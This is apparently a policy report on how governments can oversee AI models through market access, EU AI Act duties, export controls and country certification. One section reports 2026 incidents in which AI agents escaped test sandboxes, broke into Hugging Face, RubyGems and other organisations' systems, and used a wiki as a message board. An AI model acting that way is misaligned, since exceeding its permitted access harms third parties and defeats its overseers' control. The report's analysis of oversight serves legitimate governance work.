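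The comparison of safeguards has a similar problem. CAISI tested the American closed models with their developers' outside filters switched on and the Chinese models without any, reasoning that people who run an open-weight model themselves would have no such filters. This comparison is fair for those users but not for customers of Z.ai's own service. The test of political bias covers only official Chinese narratives, so it could not reveal a bias towards American ones.

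Still, CAISI has published results that do not suit the government's message, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's perfect record against public hijacking attacks. Outsiders can also check much of its work, whereas they could not check China's detentions of Panamanian ships during a political dispute. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public benchmarks, though not PortBench, because CAISI keeps its tasks private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

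## Which AI risks do market-side checks never reach?

Market-side checks can do little about harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, or harm that people in other countries cause with a downloaded copy. Both seem to have happened in 2026. Checks work much better when the harm comes from a local person or company using the model, as most everyday harms do.

### Break-ins during testing

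On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then searched its own test records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model entered the systems of real organisations. Google and OpenAI later confirmed further incidents.

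| Developer | Whose systems | Known effects | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May) | RubyGems, a site for sharing software | No new accounts for four days, over 500 malicious files removed | Independent researchers, September |
| OpenAI (July) | Hugging Face | Access to part of its infrastructure | OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | Live data, uploaded malware and a compromised company network | Anthropic, 30 July |
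| Google | Three companies | Access to their systems | Google, 18 September |

*OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) attributes the RubyGems figures to the organisation that runs the site. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems only to reach the internet, carry out harmless tasks and gather public information. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model treated the three companies as part of its test.

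Anthropic's incidents began when the company and its testing partner Irregular misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the three affected organisations noticed the intrusions at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*.

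These organisations suffered harm without anyone having to buy, download or use a model. A government test of the finished model probably would not have predicted it either. Anthropic found its three cases among about 141,000 test runs, or one in 47,000. At that rate, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would have had about a 2% chance of seeing a break-in. The rate must be higher among runs with an internet connection, but an evaluator who properly cut the tests off from the internet would see no break-ins. The harm arose partly from how the developers ran their tests, which only an inspection of that process could reveal.

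Testing can also be riskier than ordinary use, because developers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that models become more capable of complex attacks when their safeguards are off.

### Does the AI Act apply before release?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that nobody can use yet. The European Commission says it does, and told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

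Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and the case against the Commission's position starts from this. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that other lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. One could therefore argue that the exemption ends when an agent leaves the laboratory and enters a real company's network. But the Act describes real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that description.

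The Commission's reading seems to fit the purpose of the rules better, because release day is too late for a company to first consider loss of control. The narrower reading fits much of the wording better, but it would produce odd results in Anthropic's case. Two of the three models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, already had customers, while the third was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. Under the narrower reading, the AI Office might have power over the first two but not the third, although all three did much the same thing.

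Even on the Commission's reading, the Act probably doesn't cover a developer with no model on the EU market, because it defines a provider as a body that places a model there. A foreign laboratory could build a powerful model, use it only internally and have a serious accident without ever being subject to a duty under the Act.

It is also unclear what the AI Office could do about a model in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. But restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model makes sense only if it is on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another one. Pandit suggests regulators spell out what they could require, such as cutting off a model's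 internet access until the company fixes the problem.

### The report OpenAI did not file

For now the AI Office depends on what companies tell it. Its first requests to the most advanced developers asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In late November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, so it probably lacked a full count four months after OpenAI's first disclosure.

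OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but filed no formal report on RubyGems, a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about RubyGems by then and was in contact with the company. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German-language wiki that its agents used as a message board. The Commission reportedly confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report, but Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not.

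Whether OpenAI broke the law over RubyGems depends on what counts as a "serious incident", which the EU AI Act does not make clear. Experts disagree even about Hugging Face, the most serious case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report it but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that even this report was compulsory. The AI Office also could not enforce any of these duties until August, three months after the RubyGems incident.

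A clearer threshold would help only with incidents that companies know about. Anthropic could not have reported its three cases before it searched its records, which it did only after OpenAI's disclosure. If the law penalizes companies for not reporting incidents but not for failing to look for them, a company that never reviews its test records faces less legal risk. Certifiers of medical devices had a similar incentive under the 2017 ruling on breast implants. Since the RubyGems story broke, OpenAI has announced an internal system for reporting such incidents faster, and the Commission says it is discussing planned changes in safety methods with the leading developers.

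### Copies with new names

Open-weight models can enter a country without anyone offering them for sale there. In November 2026 the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of the use is hard to track.

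The committees looked closely at Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. None immediately answered Smalley's request for comment, but Airbnb had earlier told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers.

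Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and if much of the use is hard to track, nobody has a reliable count. The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter is better evidence that many businesses use them.

The investigation is also partisan. Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released it as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Outsiders cannot check part of the evidence because it is classified. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, so the chairmen's recommendations will probably need Democratic support to advance.

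The committees' point about tracing is sound, politics aside. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a warning from Congress in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Models are harder to trace than that equipment, because an engineer can find a Huawei radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, train it further, rename it and sell it inside another product.

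A government can recognise an exact copy of a model by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint completely, and further training usually changes a great many weights. An expert with both sets of weights can often still tell that one model came from the other. But a company that sells a chatbot normally keeps the weights on its own servers, so its customers cannot make the comparison.

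One of the committees' 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, like the ingredients on a food label. This would help honest companies learn what they are buying. But it relies on each supplier to declare its ingredients truthfully, and the lead in the applesauce pouches came from a grinder two steps up the supply chain.

### Could a government ban a downloadable model?

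A government can ban an open-weight model, but it cannot remove the copies. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration reportedly revived a proposal to ban Chinese models. Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce. Critics also say a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies.

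The US government's order against Anthropic shows how much easier it is to control a model that runs on its developer's servers than one whose weights are public. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). It could not have done this if it had already published the weights. Khawam concludes that controls on open-weight models can still work, but only at the right points.

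| Who could receive an order | What the order could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Hosting the model for customers | Private computers and foreign clouds |
| Model-sharing sites | The easiest downloads | Other sites and copies people already have |
| App stores | The developer's own app | The developer's website and downloaded weights |
| Large business users | Use in their own products | Renamed versions from suppliers, and small firms |

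Cloud companies are probably the most useful of these for the largest models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. But running it at a useful speed requires a server with about a terabyte of very fast memory, and most businesses would rather rent such a server than buy one. Smaller models can run on a good laptop, so an order to cloud companies would hardly affect them.

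An order of this kind would mostly change the behaviour of companies that want to obey the law. That is enough to address the worry that a Chinese model might leak customers' data or follow an attacker's hidden instructions, because the company using the model bears the risk. The order would do very little about criminals, who can keep a copy of the model and run it on stolen or foreign computers.

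### Attacks from abroad

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, relying on public reports, say the attacker probed computer networks with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

South Korea had been firmer with DeepSeek than most countries, but the company's app was back in Korean app stores well before the attacks, so this is not a pure case of a country harmed by a model it had refused. Still, the attacker did not need the app, and even a complete South Korean ban on DeepSeek would have made a difference only if the attacker was in South Korea and obeyed it.

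A hacking model can harm people even in a country that keeps it out. A contaminated medicine hurts only the people who take it, so a country that blocks it protects its own patients even if other countries let it in. Among the older cases, the closest to the hacking model is a shadow-fleet tanker, which can spill oil on a country's coast without ever calling at its ports.

The bank attacks are weaker evidence about the danger of open-weight models in general. The attacker might have succeeded with a different model or with none, and it is unclear from the reports how much DeepSeek's model contributed. The trend is more worrying. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could build complete attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Keeping a dangerous American model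 off the market therefore delayed public access to this ability by about five months.

After a model's weights are published, a country can still strengthen its banks' defences and prosecute attackers it can identify. But only the developer and the developer's government can prevent the publication. Uuk reports that Virkkunen expects more cross-border incidents and is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

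### Where local checks do work

Many AI risks arise only when someone local uses the system. A system that unfairly rejects loan applicants, exposes customers' data or gives patients bad advice does so through a bank, shop or hospital that local authorities already supervise. An inspector can test the system on the kinds of people it will serve. The result is valid even if the supplier has renamed the model, because the test measures the system's behavior rather than its origin.

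From 2 December 2027, EU rules will require certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using them. They must also update the assessment when relevant conditions change and send the results to a market surveillance authority. These organisations have staff and assets in Europe, so they have something to lose if they are caught breaking the rules.

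Local checks, like any product test, can miss problems, and the House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave. But a bank that tests its loan system on thousands of past applications should notice most unfair patterns, because these appear in ordinary use.

Harm at the point of use is probably far more common than harm from testing accidents or foreign attackers, though nobody seems to have counted either. The known damage from the testing incidents was fairly small, but it is a poor guide to future accidents because the same mistake with a test environment would do more harm with a model that is better at hacking.

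## Can market access change how AI is developed abroad?

The EU's rules have probably changed what American AI developers publish about safety, but there is little evidence that they have changed how those developers build their models. The EU's influence comes from making market access depend on what developers do while building a model, such as assessing risks during training. Some researchers want countries to go further and refuse AI from any country whose oversight is too weak, much as the United States rates foreign aviation regulators.

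### What the EU's code requires

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but gives few details. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies them. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, points out that an enforceable law backs the code, unlike earlier promises such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

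The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. Each developer that signs the Code first writes a safety framework, which defines risk tiers by measurable abilities and sets out the safeguards each tier needs. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so the developer has to plan for a more dangerous model. The developer then runs light tests during training and a full assessment before release. It may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

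The EU has more say over how an AI model is developed than a port inspector has over how a shipyard works. But the developer writes the criteria, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. It should send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by release day, or up to 15 business days later in some cases, and does not need the office's approval.

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test the model version with the fewest safeguards. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter, because few evaluators can test the most advanced models. The developer also chooses the evaluator, as manufacturers choose their certifiers, though it must explain its choice.

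The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories also promise to look for incidents, for example in media reports and incident databases.

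The security duties require developers to protect a model's weights from theft by outsiders or staff. They lapse once anyone can download a more capable model, because a thief would then gain little. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the best closed ones, the duties would lapse for most models within a year. Chinese developers would then largely determine how long an American laboratory has to guard its models under the Code.

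Signatories can also black out parts of their reports if national security law requires it. An American law could therefore limit what the AI Office sees, so even this oversight of development depends partly on the country of origin.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Microsoft and most other leading American developers as signatories to the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers are not on the list. The Commission announced 26 initial signatories in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). Its list later showed 21 plus xAI, but the large companies were still on it.

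The table compares signing with the grades that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave companies for their safety frameworks.

| Developer | Signed the Code? | Safety framework grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | C+ |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | D+ |
| Meta | No | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D− |
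| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F |

Signatories scored better on average, but this is weak evidence that signing helped, because companies that already had good frameworks had less to lose by signing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matched a draft of the Code with passages from documents that more than a dozen companies had already published, so the Code partly codified practices the industry already claimed to follow. The institute that graded the companies also campaigns for stricter AI rules, and another grader might weigh things differently.

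The Chinese developers' absence fits the deterrence formula, because a company that gives its weights away and has few paying customers in Europe would gain little from easier dealings with the AI Office.

### What has changed at American laboratories

The clearest documented change is in what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. It also says these frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

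The EU isn't solely responsible even for this, because California passed its own law on advanced AI, SB 53, in 2025. The research group METR (2025) wrote a model framework that draws on both the EU's Code and the California law, so a company that follows it satisfies both governments. Meta improved its framework without signing the Code, which could reflect the influence of either the EU or California.

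At least one signatory, Anthropic, has also loosened a promise. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to reverse changes in the latest version of its framework. The Code lets signatories rewrite their frameworks as long as they record what they changed and why.

| Duty in the Code | What signatories promise | What is documented |
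|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Stop if risks are unacceptable | Fuller frameworks, but no public case of the Code stopping a model |
| Outside evaluation | Independent tests before release | Some outside tests, partly by governments, some of which began before the Code |
| Incident reports | Report within 2 to 15 days | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not RubyGems |
| Security | Protect weights against theft | Little that outsiders can check |

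Any changes the Code has caused inside laboratories would be hard to see from outside, but employees can see them. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched one. The channel could raise the detection rate in the deterrence formula for faults that tests of a finished model miss, such as ignored warnings, but only if staff trust it.

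### Is there a Brussels effect?

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two forms. In the de facto form, companies choose to follow EU rules for products they sell in other countries too. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rules. Writing before the EU had passed the AI Act, they forecast that both forms were likely for parts of it.

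"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" (2022) forecasts that some companies will follow EU rules outside the EU even where the law doesn't require it. This depends largely on the cost of making two versions. If a rule affects an early stage of development, a company that wants a separate version for other markets has to maintain two products from that stage on, so it may prefer to build one. The paper focuses on "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices, but suggests the effect might extend to general-purpose models.

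The argument that market access can change how AI is developed abroad seems strong for training, since companies don't want to pay for a large training run twice. It is much weaker for filters, labels and release dates, which a company can vary cheaply by country.

The main part of the forecast is still untested, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* had already expected a smaller Brussels effect than forecast, and Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act could even reduce the global reach of EU policy. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that the effect is less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media.

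The evidence on whether governments copy each other's rules is also mixed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical trigger, such as the amount of computing used in training. The study traces the shared functions to a small set of international reference points that many countries use, though EU influence is another possible explanation.

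Companies can also respond to strict rules by delaying products or withholding them from a market. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after releasing it in most of the world. In 2024, Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that can interpret images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Both cases predate the duties for models in the EU's AI Act and mainly concerned data protection, so they are poor evidence of how companies respond to the Act.

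A delayed release can help the importing country if users elsewhere find the faults first. Withholding an open-weight model from the EU helps much less, because anyone outside can pass on a copy. If many developers stayed out of the EU market, the EU would also lose its influence over how they work.

### How aviation judges foreign regulators

Aviation rules go further than the AI Act, because a country's airlines can lose market access when its regulator falls short. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. It judges the regulator rather than each airline, as the US does for imported meat. If a country fails, the FAA can restrict its airlines' flights to the United States.

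Mexico lost its top U.S. aviation safety rating in May 2021, so its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023. This is a good sign that the threat of restricted market access can get a government to change its laws, at least when its airlines depend heavily on the American market.

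The EU publishes a list of airlines it bans from its airspace, and the list can include every airline under a regulator the EU does not trust. The first list, in 2006, included almost all airlines from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and they were still banned nearly two decades later. Like the weakest ship registries, a regulator whose airlines hardly fly to Europe has little reason to reform to satisfy the EU. The ban still protects European passengers, but not people on domestic flights in Congo.

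There is little good evidence on whether either scheme prevents accidents. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold rise in passengers. But aircraft, engines and navigation also improved enormously. A better test would compare countries that narrowly failed an FAA assessment with those that narrowly passed.

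### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking that each country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

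In one version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions itself in order to be certified. In many international agreements, each member would rather leave it to others to punish a violator, but here a government would have to change its own law to avoid punishing one. However, launching the scheme would take more political will, and it could collapse if a few large markets left.

The researchers cite a 2022 study of international treaties in support of trade penalties. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those enforced through trade or finance did better. Part of that difference may come from the treaties' subject matter, since governments often have commercial reasons to comply with trade agreements anyway.

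They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. In 2022, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But these figures measure whether countries have the right rules, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

### Who would judge the United States and China?

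The proposal assumes that the leading AI countries have already begun to regulate development. The standards it outlines include licences for large training runs, the companies that carry them out and large data centres. The United States has no general licensing system of this kind, and China's filing system concentrates on services for the public. Both countries might fail to meet the standards, and few others would accept a ban on AI from both, because it would shut out nearly all the most advanced models.

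Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. These countries might not join without such seats, but the seats would let the two countries whose laboratories matter most help decide whether their own oversight was good enough. The researchers acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear power or aviation.

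Aviation offers a precedent for judging a powerful regulator. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did. Other regulators followed and later did their own reviews before letting it fly again. They did not need an international body to rule against the United States. However, the crashes gave regulators a visible reason to act, whereas an AI laboratory's poor security may cause no visible harm for years. China's detentions of Panamanian ships show that countries can also use such powers for political ends.

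### What a small market can demand

A country's leverage depends on what the developer would lose by leaving its market. For example, a developer that earns €100 million a year in profit in a country would leave rather than meet training conditions that cost it €300 million a year. If five such countries set the same conditions, complying once would protect €500 million a year in profit, and the developer would stay. If each country set different conditions that cost €300 million a year to meet, the developer would leave all five.

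Agreement on details matters as much as market size, and the twenty middle powers' rules differ in most details. Small countries would probably do better to adopt a larger market's conditions than to write their own. Trager and colleagues also discuss clubs of like-minded countries. Clubs could start faster than a global body because they involve fewer countries, and their members would be more willing to share information with one another. A club without the United States or China would still need enough customers to make leaving its market expensive.

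### Checking claims about training

A foreign regulator cannot see a training run by testing the model, but it might be able to check the computers used for training. Trager and colleagues suggest that data centres should account for their AI chips and report large training runs, and that regulators should verify that a project ran on the hardware the developer declared. They also suggest exploring a registry that gives each chip a unique identity.

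Large training runs are hard to hide in principle because they need many chips. A chip doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 630 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while 10,000 such chips would take about 23 days.

The proposal's example thresholds would require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 chips. But a data centre with 900 of these chips could complete a run of that size in about 26 days without needing a licence. The researchers say that thresholds must change over time, partly because better algorithms get more out of the same computing, and that developers could get around them by splitting a run between sites.

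Chip records also show only how much computing a developer used, not whether it tested for dangerous abilities or took a warning from its staff seriously. Outside auditors with access to the company could look into that, and in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous assessments of this kind at the leading companies. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that much would depend on who chose and paid the auditors.

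An import ban would be hard to enforce, because customs officers would have to know which model was inside a product, even if a company had renamed it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

### What trade law allows

Trade law would probably permit well-designed restrictions. Trager and colleagues say it is debatable whether existing trade agreements cover AI. If they do, countries can still restrict imports to protect life and health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industry. The agreements also contain an exception for essential security interests.

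A country that relies on the health and safety exception may have to show that its restriction is necessary. World Trade Organization panels weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. International standards would make it harder to accuse a country of inventing rules to favour its own companies.

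The last part of this test could be a problem for a ban on every model from a country, because an exporter could argue that the importing country should test the models instead, as CAISI tests Chinese ones. That argument is strong for hacking ability or resistance to hijacking, which tests measure fairly well. It is much weaker for hidden behaviour or careless development, so a ban would be easier to defend if it rested on risks that no test on arrival can find.

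### Shared tests, a proposed board and talks

No government has adopted country certification for AI, and current proposals are more modest. For example, Uuk reports that the campaign groups' November 2026 letter to EU leaders asked the EU to verify the computing use and evaluation results that developers declare. This would require more staff but no new treaty, and developers would have to give access to records that are mostly outside Europe.

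National institutes have started to share the work of testing AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, according to Christoph. Its members are developing common approaches to evaluation and documentation. Shared testing should work better for models than for ships, because copies of a model are identical. But common tests examine mainly the finished product, and they don't give members a shared power to keep a model off the market.

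The letter also asked the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. A similar board for AI could spread good practice and warn of new risks, but it would depend on national governments to act.

Some pressure now comes from AI developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as Soares reports. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss the pace of development. A company that fears losing ground to rivals if it slows down alone may welcome a rule that binds them all.

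Such a rule would need the United States and China. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The incident channel could give each government some of the information that the AI Office now has to request from companies, but only if the other government chooses to share it.
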